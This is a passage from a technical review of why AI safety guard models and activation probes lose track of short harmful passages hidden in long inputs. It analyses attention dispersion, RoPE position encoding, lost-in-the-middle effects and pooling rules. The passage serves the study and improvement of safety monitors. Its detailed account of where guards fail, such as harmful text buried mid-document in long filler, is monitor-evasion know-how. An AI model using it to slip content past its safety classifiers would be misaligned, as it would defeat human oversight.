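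The researchers examined layer 19, from which point the model has effectively settled on the first digit of its answer:

| Documents | Relevant document's share of the attention output | Queries for which at least one head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% |

The total size of the attention output fell by only 36%, so later layers still received a fairly strong vector, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

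The middle rows look like dispersion, since some head often still ranks the right document first while that document's share of the output collapses. Dispersion alone doesn't explain the last row, because with fixed logits it would reduce the right document's weight but leave it in first place. Here other documents usually outscored it in every head, and its own highest logit fell as the collection grew. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dispersion alone, but a larger collection also has more documents that happen to match the query better, and they had filled their collection with close competitors. Ordinary filler around a harmful request should contain fewer close competitors.

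### How a signal can survive

A model can learn larger logit gaps, but training on short texts does little to encourage them. At 256 tokens, increasing the gap from 8 to 10 raises the needle's weight from 92% to 99%. At 32,768 tokens, the same increase raises it from 8% to 40%. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the training signal for pushing logits apart may vanish once attention is sharp. This could matter for guard models, which train mostly on short text. In the Llama 2 experiments, training on longer contexts reduced attention entropy, while training on the same number of tokens in shorter contexts hardly changed it.

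Larger gaps between logits sharpen attention, but they require large parameters, which encourage overfitting. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) finds that sharp attention also makes gradients unstable. Many recent models deliberately limit the logits. Tao, Qiao and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) that Qwen 3, the basis of Qwen3Guard, rescales query and key vectors to control their lengths before taking the dot product. This keeps training stable, but a longer query vector no longer produces sharper attention.

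*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) illustrates how tight such a limit is. In its small model, a learned multiplier called the gain sets the range of the logits, and a gain of 1 keeps them between about −8 and 8. A needle at 8 among unrelated filler at 0 would keep half the weight among roughly 3,000 tokens. If the head could lower the filler to −8, the needle would keep half the weight among 8.9 million. The paper sets the initial gain to 2, which quadruples this range, to suit sequences of up to 224 tokens. The largest gains then roughly doubled in training, so normalisation doesn't fix the range permanently. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest logit rose early in training and then levelled off.

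A longer needle also helps, because the lemma limits the weight of a single token, not the total weight of a group. If all 20 tokens of the request in the running example have a gap of 5.69, their combined weight falls from 0.96 in a 256-token input to 0.15 in a 32,768-token input. If the needle repeats so that its share of the input stays constant, its combined weight need not fall as the input grows. In a model with seven billion parameters, Tao and colleagues found that a measure of the contrast between attention to evidence and attention to distractors rose from 0.27 with one needle to 0.42 with three.

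Several attention layers can work in stages. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small transformers that sort numbers. In the version that also worked on longer lists, the first attention layer could narrow the range the second had to search. An early layer in a guard might similarly combine the words of a request into a vector that stands out more clearly as harmful, giving later heads a larger gap. Depth can also make dispersion worse, because once a layer's attention disperses, its outputs become more alike, leaving smaller differences for the next layer to use.

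Finally, a small weight on a rare signal may be enough if its value vector is distinctive, because the variation in long filler partly averages out. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) proves that attention over $n$ tokens from one distribution approaches a fixed limit, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The signal then has to stand out from the remaining variation in the filler rather than outweigh the filler as a whole.

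A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that filler values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in the direction that signals harm, and that the needle's value there is 1. With equal filler logits, the needle's contribution divided by the standard deviation of the filler's contribution is

$$\frac{e^g}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For a gap of 5.69, this ratio is about 18 at 256 tokens, 1.6 at 32,768 and 0.3 at a million. If the needle's value were five times as large, the ratio at 32,768 tokens would be about 8, and the needle should be easy to detect even with less than 1% of the weight. A ratio of 1 requires a gap of only $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(n-1)$, half the gap required for the needle to keep half the weight. Detection is harder in real text, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and their variation averages out more slowly.

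*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) notes that a fixed group of tokens must lose all influence at infinite length, yet this would exclude functions that transformers can compute in practice. A large enough gap can keep most of the attention on the right token at lengths far beyond those used in training, as *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves for a copying task. In guard models, Chen and colleagues found that attention to the needle fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, far less than the 60-fold drop for a single token with a gap of 5.69.

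### Representational collapse and over-squashing

Two older ideas, representational collapse and over-squashing, are easy to confuse with dispersion. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that collapse can happen in transformers. They also extended the idea of over-squashing to language models from graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked nodes. They started from a surprising mistake by Gemini 1.5, then a leading model. When they asked it for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

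Representational collapse means that two different inputs produce almost the same vector at the last position after all the layers. The theorem compares an input with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the input grows. Limited numerical precision eventually makes them identical, so the model cannot give the two inputs different answers. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of precision for a sequence of about 50 ones. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

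The proof of collapse uses dispersion, because the extra token's weight has to go to zero. But dispersion concerns single weights in one head, whereas collapse concerns what the whole network can distinguish. Collapse also requires the last token to repeat, since otherwise residual connections could carry the difference straight to the output. Barbero and colleagues give a counterexample to collapse in general, in which the attention patterns for logits alternating 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 do not converge as length grows. A harmful request in varied prose is not much like a row of ones, so collapse in this strict sense probably explains few of the misses by guard models.

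Over-squashing concerns how much the final vector changes when one input token changes. In each layer, information from a token can stay at its position through the residual connection or move to a later position through attention. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on the token's influence by multiplying the weights along each possible path to the last position and adding up the products. In a two-layer model with five tokens, the first token has five such paths and the last has one. Early tokens therefore have more paths to affect the classifier's output, but their influence also depends on the weights along those paths.

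The derivation treats attention weights as independent of the input. It also gives only an upper limit on a token's influence, so a token with many paths may still have little influence. The prediction that early needles are easier to detect fits Ghorbanpour and Fraser's finding that models detected harmful sentences better near the beginning of a list. It fits less well with LongGuard's prompts, where needles at the very end were among the easier ones except in the longest inputs. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens, which would offset the fact that these tokens have fewer paths. The dispersion lemma, by contrast, sets the same limits for a token at any position.

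## Positions and distances the model was not trained on

Position encodings make attention depend on where a token is, so they can cause failures that dispersion alone would not.

### How RoPE turns distance into angles

RoPE splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Rotating the query and the key by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the distance $m$ between the two tokens matters. The logit is a sum of waves:

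$$S(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} A_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n), \qquad \omega_n = B^{-n/h}$$

There are $h$ pairs, or components, and $B$ is a constant called the base. The content of the two tokens determines $A_n$ and $\varphi_n$, where $A_n$ is a constant times the product of the two arrows' lengths and $\varphi_n$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation.

The components of a RoPE attention head rotate at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a head with 64 components and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest component makes more than 5,200 full turns and the slowest makes about 0.01 of a turn.

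A fast component passes through every angle many times in training, so a longer input produces no new angles for it. But 22 of the 64 components in this example don't complete a full turn in 32,768 tokens. The 50th turns by about 81 degrees over that distance and 163 degrees over twice that distance. If its two arrows start out aligned, its contribution to the logit falls from $A$ at distance zero to $0.15A$ at 32,768 tokens and $-0.95A$ at 65,536. The component therefore counts against a match between the two tokens at twice the training length, although it always counted in favour of one within the training window.

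Trained models seem to use the slow components for content. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that queries and keys have most of their length in the slowest components, which barely rotate over typical distances and so let related tokens match at any separation. The researchers also trained models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters with learnable rotation speeds. Training pushed the speeds of components that were too slow for the training window towards zero. It also produced one dominant component with a period of about 2.2 times the training length, at training lengths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. This component makes slightly less than half a turn within the window, so it can act as a penalty that grows steadily with distance between tokens. Beyond about 1.1 times the training length, the penalty would start to shrink.

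Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, describe how rotation beyond the trained range also damages the separation between keys and queries, which normally form distinct clusters. Attention sinks then stop working properly, so weight that a head would have put on a sink can end up on ordinary tokens. The paper proposes rotating only some of the dimensions, at high speed.

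A small enough RoPE base avoids unfamiliar angles, because even the slowest components complete a full turn during training, but the model can still lose distant information. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model with an unsuitable base can continue to predict the next word well while losing the ability to retrieve information from far back. According to the paper, this happens because RoPE favors similar tokens over random ones less strongly as distance grows. The paper derives a minimum base for each context length.

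### A controlled test in small models

Hu and colleagues varied the position encoding and the attention design separately, in models with 345 million parameters and a training window of 8,192 tokens (8K). They trained each model on about 30 billion tokens and converted 5% of the samples into retrieval tasks. They tested the models on 100 inputs for each task and length. The model had to return one planted item in the single-needle task, pick the right item among several in the multi-key task, and follow a chain of statements in variable tracking.

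They tested HoPE as well as RoPE. HoPE keeps the fast rotations and stops the slow ones. In their version, every remaining rotation has a period of at most 4,096 tokens, so all its angles occur in training. The table gives single-needle accuracy, in percent, for models with ordinary full attention.

| Position encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
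| RoPE with YaRN | 100 | 99 | 92 | 74 | 44 |
| HoPE | 100 | 99 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| HoPE with sharper attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

YaRN changes the rotation speeds after training. For an input $s$ times as long as the training window, it divides the speed of the slowest components by $s$, which keeps their angles within the range reached in training. In this experiment, the slowest components were those that make less than one turn within the window. Components that make more than 32 turns kept their speed, since longer inputs give them no unfamiliar angles and the model needs them to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Components in between got a mixture of the original and reduced speeds. YaRN also sharpens attention by a factor that grows with $\ln s$, so it is unclear whether the changed angles or the sharpening restored the accuracy.

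On inputs of 16K, the HoPE model had as many competing tokens as the RoPE model but scored 99% without sharpening, so unfamiliar angles must account for nearly all of the RoPE model's collapse. At 64K the HoPE model failed too, although its angles were still familiar. Multiplying its queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of position, and reaches only 1.21 at 64K, restored its score to 100%, which suggests that dispersion caused the failure. In these models, then, position failure begins just past the training window, and dispersion becomes the main cause of failure at four to eight times the window's length.

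The repairs work less well on harder tasks. With YaRN, the RoPE model's accuracy on multi-key retrieval fell only from 99% at 8K to 93% at 16K, but its accuracy on variable tracking fell from 42% to 21%. The sharpened HoPE model scored 48% on multi-key retrieval at 128K.

Larger models also gain from a correction to positions alone. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which have a native window of 32,768 tokens. The method leaves RoPE unchanged for tokens up to 2,048 positions apart. For more distant tokens, it gives groups of neighbours the same position number, using the smallest groups that fit the input into the trained range (groups of four for a 128K input). Every token keeps its own key and value, and the method does not sharpen the softmax. Average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.2% across the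 13 RULER tasks, six lengths from 4K to 128K and the three models.

YaRN with one fixed factor for all lengths averaged 67.2% in the same test, slightly worse than no correction. It helped the largest model and hurt the smallest, whose score fell from 60.9% to 53.0%. A fixed factor also slows the rotations in short inputs, which need no correction. Chen and colleagues give a YaRN factor of 4 for PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, so those two guards might have done somewhat worse on short texts because of it. Any such loss was small for PolyGuard, which had the highest recall of all the guards at 256 words.

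### Models without a position encoding

Some models have no explicit position encoding (NoPE). They can still infer position, because later tokens can draw on more preceding text. Longer inputs don't expose these models to unfamiliar rotation angles, but the models can still overfit to the positions in their training window.

Hu and colleagues tested this in a sparse attention design called HiLS, in which each query attends to 32 selected chunks of text and the most recent 512 tokens. They trained small networks, called position probes, to predict a token's position from its vectors. These are different from the activation probes that detect harm. A score of 0% means a position probe does no better than always guessing the same position, and 100% means it makes no errors.

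Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the NoPE model's position score rose from 40% to 47%. Its retrieval accuracy, averaged over the three tasks, rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. So further training at a fixed length improved retrieval within that length but made it much worse at longer lengths. In the HoPE version of HiLS, the position score stayed between 14% and 15%, and single-needle accuracy was still 99% at 512K.

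A further test gives less clear support for positional overfitting. The researchers trained position probes on the first 8K tokens and applied them to 32K inputs. In the middle layers of the NoPE model, the probes' errors stayed low up to about 16K and then grew, much as single-needle accuracy held at 92% at 16K and dropped to 44% at 32K. But the probe errors followed the same pattern in a model with T5's encoding, which still scored 99% at 32K. T5's method adds a learned number to the logit for each range of distances, and in this model all distances beyond 128 tokens share the same number. Less accurate information about absolute position evidently doesn't have to hurt retrieval. The evidence for positional overfitting comes mainly from the training runs, and from only a few models.

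### Concentrated attention on the wrong text

A model with familiar angles and steadily concentrated attention should keep finding the needle if position and dispersion were the only problems. Hu and colleagues checked this by lengthening the input with earlier text only and measuring attention entropy on the same final tokens at every length. In the full-attention HoPE model, mean entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens and about 1,180 tokens, respectively.

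For the sparse designs, they also recorded how often at least one layer ranked the block of text containing the needle first when selecting what to attend to.

| Attention and position encoding | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 32K | Accuracy at 128K | Entropy change, 8K to 64K | Needle's block ranked first at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, HoPE | 100% | 75% | 0% | 2.64 | – |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 85% | 13% | 0% | 1.38 | 1% |
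| Native Sparse Attention, HoPE | 89% | 25% | 9% | 0.31 | 10% |
| HiLS, HoPE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 98% |
| HiLS, T5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 0.81 | 98% |
| HiLS, NoPE | 99% | 44% | 3% | 1.45 | 74% |
| HiLS, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.73 | 2% |

Native Sparse Attention, which selects a fixed number of blocks for each query, kept its entropy almost as stable as HiLS with HoPE did, but it still lost most of its accuracy by 32K. The needle's block was among its top eight in 84% of tests at 8K and 34% at 64K. Its attention remained concentrated, but increasingly on the wrong blocks. Stable entropy is therefore not enough for retrieval, because entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not which blocks receive it.

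Ranking the right block highly doesn't seem to be enough either. At 32K, the NoPE version of HiLS ranked the needle's block first in 91% of tests and among the top eight in every test, yet its accuracy was 44%. Hu and colleagues attribute this model's failure to poorer ranking at longer lengths. That may be part of the cause, but with the needle's block ranked first in 91% of tests, something must also go wrong after the selection.

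The entropy of the RoPE version of HiLS had already changed by 2.37 at 16K, although it attends to a limited number of tokens. Unfamiliar angles can apparently alter how widely attention spreads. This complicates using entropy as a sign of dispersion, because a change beyond the training window could come from position failure, additional competing tokens, or both.

These results come from very small models on retrieval tasks that resemble part of their training data. They show how the mechanisms can act separately, but not how much each contributes in a guard model with 8 billion parameters.

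### Failures inside the training window

Familiar angles don't guarantee correct attention. Wu and colleagues analyse two failures that RoPE can cause at any length.

The first is semantic reversal, in which distance alone changes which of two keys matches a query better. Let $D(m)$ be the logit of the key that should match better minus that of the other when both are at distance $m$. A reversal has occurred if $D(0)$ is positive and $D(m)$ is negative. Wu and colleagues give the example of the query "country", which should match "France" better than "chair" but may not at some distance. In a guard, a harmless word could outscore a harmful one in the same way.

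Fast components cause much of the trouble. As the distance varies, their sum behaves like random noise with a mean near zero. If the whole margin $D(m)$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the window, the fraction of distances with a reversal is roughly

$$p_{\text{rev}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of $2\sigma$ gives reversals at 2% of distances, and a mean of $0.5\sigma$ gives 31%. In a longer window, more components complete many turns and average out to almost nothing, which removes their support for the mean. Once all of them do so, the fraction approaches one half and the preference is a coin toss.

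The second failure is positional insensitivity, where moving a key by one token changes the logit too little to distinguish neighbouring positions. The slow components cause this because they hardly change from one token to the next. Strengthening the fast components makes neighbouring positions easier to distinguish but also makes reversals more likely. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given comparison between two keys and given tolerances for both failures, there can be a length beyond which at least one tolerance must be exceeded. The theorem assumes that the query and key vectors stay the same at every length and that the normal approximation is accurate enough. It also covers only one comparison in one head, while a real model has hundreds of heads that can divide the work.

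Reversal looks like the greater risk for a guard, because it must detect harmful words at any distance but rarely needs their exact position. Word order within the needle does matter, but early layers can capture that order over short distances.

To test whether the theory is useful in practice, Wu and colleagues measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, while multi-key retrieval was more prone to insensitivity. They then rescaled the fast components in 5% or 10% of the heads, without retraining. They weakened these components or stopped their rotation where reversal seemed the bigger problem, and strengthened them elsewhere. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25 points.

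Those figures are weak evidence, because they are the best results from a search over several strengths and were not checked on fresh examples. The samples were also small. In the 20-point gain, Qwen got 6 of 25 counting questions right instead of 1, and in the 25-point gain, Llama got 3 of 12 right instead of none. Too much rescaling can also sharply reduce accuracy. On one multi-key task, where the diagnosis indicated that the fast components should be stronger, doubling them in 5% of the heads cut Llama's accuracy from 83% to 5%, while Qwen's rose from 96% to 97%. The theory describes a real weakness of RoPE, but it doesn't yet reliably predict what will help a particular model.

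### Needles in the middle

Neither needle share nor distance can explain how recall varies by position in LongGuard's results. Chen and colleagues put needles at the start of the text, one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the way through, and at the end. If recall depended only on needle share, it would be the same at all five positions.

The guards caught more at the start and end of the text than in the middle. On prompts, average recall was 6.7 points higher at the start and end than at the three inner positions at 256 words, and 30.9 points higher at 16,384 words. On responses, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points. Language models often show the same weakness when they answer questions about long texts, which researchers call the lost-in-the-middle effect.

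Each needle apparently appears at only one place for a given length, so comparing places also means comparing different needles. If the places were equally common, each had roughly 150 unsafe prompts. Chance could explain a gap of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points or the gap's growth with length. At 32,768 words the gap narrowed because recall at the end of prompts fell sharply, possibly through truncation.

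Needles at the start of the text are among the easiest to detect, even though they are the farthest from the decision token. If unfamiliar angles caused the misses, these needles should be the hardest to detect. A steady decline of attention with distance doesn't fit either, because recall would then rise all the way from the start of the text to the end.

Chen and colleagues suggest that guards have learned from the layout of chats which positions to focus on. In a prompt, the instruction often comes at the beginning or the end. In a response, the opening tends to reveal whether the chatbot is complying. This fits how the results for responses differed from those for prompts. On responses, recall was highest at the start at every length, and guards detected needles at the end no better than those in the middle. Nearly all of the 17.9-point gap must then come from the start, which would put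 recall there about 36 points above the middle.

Training data could easily teach such a habit. In the corpus Lenin and colleagues described for their own guard, nearly all unsafe responses were harmful from the first words. The over-squashing account, in which early tokens have more paths to the final vector, might also help explain why the start has an advantage, but not why the end does.

The effect varies a lot between guards. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap was 44 points for NemotronReasoning and 38 for both GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed much better at all positions, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly everything at every position. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard share a base model, but Chen and colleagues name only YuFeng-XGuard as a clear case of the effect. This suggests that at least some of the effect comes more from fine-tuning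 than from the base model's position encoding.

### Long training windows and short fine-tuning

A guard model has two relevant training lengths, the context window of its base model and the length of its fine-tuning texts. Llama 3.1, for example, has a context window of about 128,000 tokens, but fine-tuning texts are nearly always short.

The base model's context window determines which rotation angles are unfamiliar to the network. LlamaGuard3, which derives from Llama 3.1, lost 40 points of recall as inputs grew from 256 to 4,096 words. The longer inputs are about 5,500 tokens, far within Llama 3.1's window, so unfamiliar angles cannot explain that loss. They could contribute to losses in Qwen3Guard-Gen at 32,768 words and in ShieldGemma beyond 8,192 tokens. Recall also fell when Chen and colleagues filled the input with copies of the needle. They list positional extrapolation as one possible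 reason, but it could apply only to the few guards whose inputs exceeded the base model's window.

Fine-tuning on short inputs could still cause a position problem of its own. It changes the query and key vectors, and therefore $A_n$ and $\varphi_n$, based only on short distances. Over 300 tokens, a component with a period of 30,000 tokens turns by less than four degrees, so fine-tuning can use it as a near-constant to match the decision token with harmful words. At a distance of 15,000 tokens, the same component has made half a turn and lowers the attention score instead of raising it. The base model's training included that angle, but fine-tuning never trained the guard to recognise harm at it.

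Chen and colleagues found some evidence that training on short texts does limited damage. They compared six guards with their base models on inputs of up to 32,768 words. Largely the same attention heads picked out the needle in both, and the most relevant heads gave it more attention in the guard than in the base model. By this measure, fine-tuning on short texts had strengthened the models' reading of distant harmful passages. The guards' high recall for needles at the start of long inputs also suggests that they can use distant evidence.

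A more direct test would keep the text short but skip position numbers, so that RoPE encodes the needle as thousands of tokens away from the decision token. The needle's share of the text and the number of competing tokens would stay the same, so any fall in recall would have to come from distance.

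## What pooling does to a few telling tokens

An activation probe's pooling rule is an explicit formula, so its effect is easier to isolate than the effects of attention or position encoding. Simple math is enough to predict what each rule does to a 20-token needle, and experiments can test the prediction.

### The pooling rules

Let $s_t$ be the score that a probe gives to token $t$ in an input of $n$ tokens. These are the common ways of turning the scores into one number:

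| Pooling rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$ |
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t s_t$, with $\alpha_t = \exp(a_t) / \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(a_j)$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Rolling window of $w$ tokens | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$ |

Softmax-weighted rules differ in how they compute $a_t$. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) introduced a version that derives the weights from the scores themselves, so high-scoring tokens count for more. An attention probe instead learns a separate query vector and computes $a_t$ as the dot product of that query with the token's activation. The query is the same for every text, unlike the queries inside a transformer. If all the $a_t$ are nearly equal, softmax pooling is close to a plain mean.

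Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can keep a running average $A_t$ as the text comes in, without storing earlier tokens:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t (s_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(a_j)}$$

This means the probe needs little compute, and makes it easy to see what happens to a needle near the start of a text. Each later filler token pulls the average slightly towards its own score, while a running maximum stays at the needle's score.

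A moving average reduces the weight of older tokens at a fixed rate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$ and use the highest $m_t$ as the score for the whole sequence. The last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight in each average, so this is nearly a rolling window of three tokens. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax rule gives each token one score per head, then sums each head's highest score.

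The term "max pooling" covers two operations. A probe can score every token and keep the highest score, as in the table. The probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) instead pool the activation vectors first and score the result. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each dimension, and those values can come from different tokens. With mean pooling, a linear probe gives the same score in either order.

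### Signal and noise

Suppose that filler scores vary independently around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $k$ needle tokens score higher by $\mu$ on average. The needle raises the mean of all $n$ scores by $k\mu/n$. The mean also varies by chance, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing one by the other gives its signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{k\mu/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

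With max pooling, the needle's score must exceed the highest filler score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected highest filler score is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which grows very slowly with $n$. The table uses $k = 20$ and $\mu = 6\sigma$.

| Input length in tokens | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean | Limit on the expected highest filler score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 7.5 | 3.3σ |
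| 32,768 | 0.66 | 4.6σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 5.3σ |

The expected maxima are about half a σ below these limits. The highest of the 20 needle scores averages 7.9σ, which is still about 3σ above the expected maximum of the filler scores in a million tokens. The mean is nearly useless at that length, since a threshold on it that flags 0.1% of harmless inputs would catch only about 0.15% of harmful ones.

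With max pooling, a fixed threshold produces more false alarms as inputs get longer. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless 256-token inputs. A million-token input is as long as about 3,900 of these, and a high score anywhere in it triggers the alarm, so the same threshold would flag 98% of harmless million-token inputs. Raising the threshold to 6σ would reduce that to 0.1% and would miss about one harmful input in a million. In this model, a better threshold is therefore enough to make max pooling work, but not mean pooling.

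Rolling windows help with weaker needles. If $\mu$ is only 2σ, the highest needle score averages 3.9σ, which is below the highest filler score in a million tokens, about 4.9σ. Averaging over ten tokens reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, but a window inside the needle still has a mean of 2σ. That is 6.3 times the reduced noise, while the highest filler window should reach at most about 5.3 times the reduced noise. A window much wider than the needle would dilute the signal again, as mean pooling does.

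Softmax pooling can behave like either rule, depending on how large a gap in $a_t$ the probe has learned. The probe's softmax is also subject to dispersion, so the gap it needs grows with input length. For the 20 needle tokens to hold half the weight, their $a_t$ must exceed the filler's by 2.5 in an input of 256 tokens and by 10.8 in an input of a million.

Real scores violate these assumptions in ways that make both rules less effective. A harmless text about network security may score slightly higher at every token than one about gardening, and averaging over tokens does not remove this difference. If whole texts vary with a standard deviation of just 0.1σ, the mean's ratio falls from 4.0 at 256 tokens to 0.0012 at a million. The maximum is less reliable if harmless tokens get extreme scores more often than a normal distribution predicts. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier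 tails, the highest score among a million harmless tokens would average 9.7σ, well above the needle's 8σ. Only an experiment can show whether max pooling works on very long texts.

The mean works well when the signal is spread across the whole text. If every token of a 256-token text scores half a $\sigma$ higher than usual, the mean's signal-to-noise ratio is 8, while the highest score rises by only half a $\sigma$.

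### Multiple-instance learning

Machine-learning researchers studied this trade-off long before activation probes existed. In multiple-instance learning, the training data come in bags of instances, with labels only for the bags. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a molecule that can take many shapes. Chemists can measure whether the molecule has an effect but not which shape causes it. Under the field's standard assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance, called a witness. The witness rate is the proportion of instances in positive bags that are witnesses.

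A long text can be treated as a bag of tokens, and the share of tokens that carry the signal is roughly its witness rate. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that when this rate is very low, averaging leaves those tokens with little effect. They also describe the opposite problem. If one positive instance is enough to make a bag positive, a classifier that wrongly marks 1% of the instances in each negative bag as positive will misclassify every negative bag, even though it labels 99% of those instances correctly.

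Some problems don't fit the standard assumption that one positive instance makes the whole input positive. A traffic jam takes many cars, so a classifier that looks for jams in road images has to accumulate evidence. Methods that average also tolerate labelling errors better, because one stray positive instance hardly changes the result.

In *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning*, Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in medical images. A microscope slide can yield tens of thousands of small tiles, and in most of the tumour slides they used for testing, at most 1% of the tiles showed the tumour. For a controlled test, they made bags of 100 handwritten digits and labelled a bag positive if it contained a single 9. Learned attention pooling had been almost perfect with 200 training bags when about 10% of the digits in positive bags were nines. At 1%,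 it rarely worked with 50 to 150 bags and became competitive only at about 350. Attention can apparently learn to find rare signals, but it needs more training examples when they are rarer.

Even those bags were easy compared with long text, because one digit in 100 is about 16 times the needle's share of the 32,768 tokens in the running example. However, Carbonneau and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Sabato and Tishby that the difficulty of learning depends only mildly on the number of instances per bag. That agrees with the slow growth of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so a large bag need not be a serious obstacle for a method that looks for a single witness.

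### Why averaging works in search engines

Averaging is the standard pooling method in text encoders, the embedding models that search systems use, though it seems a poor choice for long texts. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much information it loses.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that averaging dilutes varied texts. Take $k$ sentence vectors of length one. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance between two of them, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the average cosine distance between a sentence and the pooled vector. (Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.) Then

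$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

The more the sentences differ, the worse the pooled vector represents the average sentence. However, it can represent the average sentence well and still represent a needle badly. Suppose 99 filler sentences have identical vectors and the needle's vector is orthogonal to them. $C_{\text{mean}}$ is then only 0.01, so the text counts as barely diluted, but the needle's distance from the pooled vector is 0.99.

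Another of their theorems shows that averaging each vector in a collection with randomly chosen others brings the vectors closer together, and that the effect grows with the number of vectors in each average. When distance is measured by dot products, the proved effect is tiny, shrinking the average distance in a collection of 100 vectors by at most 1%. The effect is much larger in cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. If two random sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.4, two averages of ten random sentences have a similarity of about 0.87.

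Their experiments separate length from content, much as LongGuard's repeated needles do. When they repeated each sentence up to ten times, a search for the original sentence still returned the right text almost every time. When they joined each sentence to one other sentence, the rate dropped to about 70%, and it fell further with nine others. These drops probably overstate the damage, because several of the joined texts contained the sentence and only one counted as correct, but unrelated text still did far more harm than length.

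*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) provides counter-evidence. It measures how often two texts have similar average token vectors even though the vectors spread out differently around the average, a difference that averaging hides. On a scale from 0 to 1, this loss averaged 0.40 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.02 for GTE-base, an encoder fine-tuned from it, over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. Seven of the eight fine-tuned encoders lost less than the models they came from. Fine-tuning tends to make the token vectors within a text more alike, so their mean represents them well.

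The two results are compatible. Averaging preserves what the tokens of a text have in common, which is usually what a search engine needs, but the needle is the part that the other tokens don't share. If attention has already made all the vectors alike, the needle may no longer stand out even before pooling. Hara and colleagues' measure would hardly detect this loss, because 20 harmful tokens among 32,768 barely change the average or the spread. Their published example also compares single sentences, so the paper offers little evidence about rare signals in long texts.

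### Gemini probes on very long prompts

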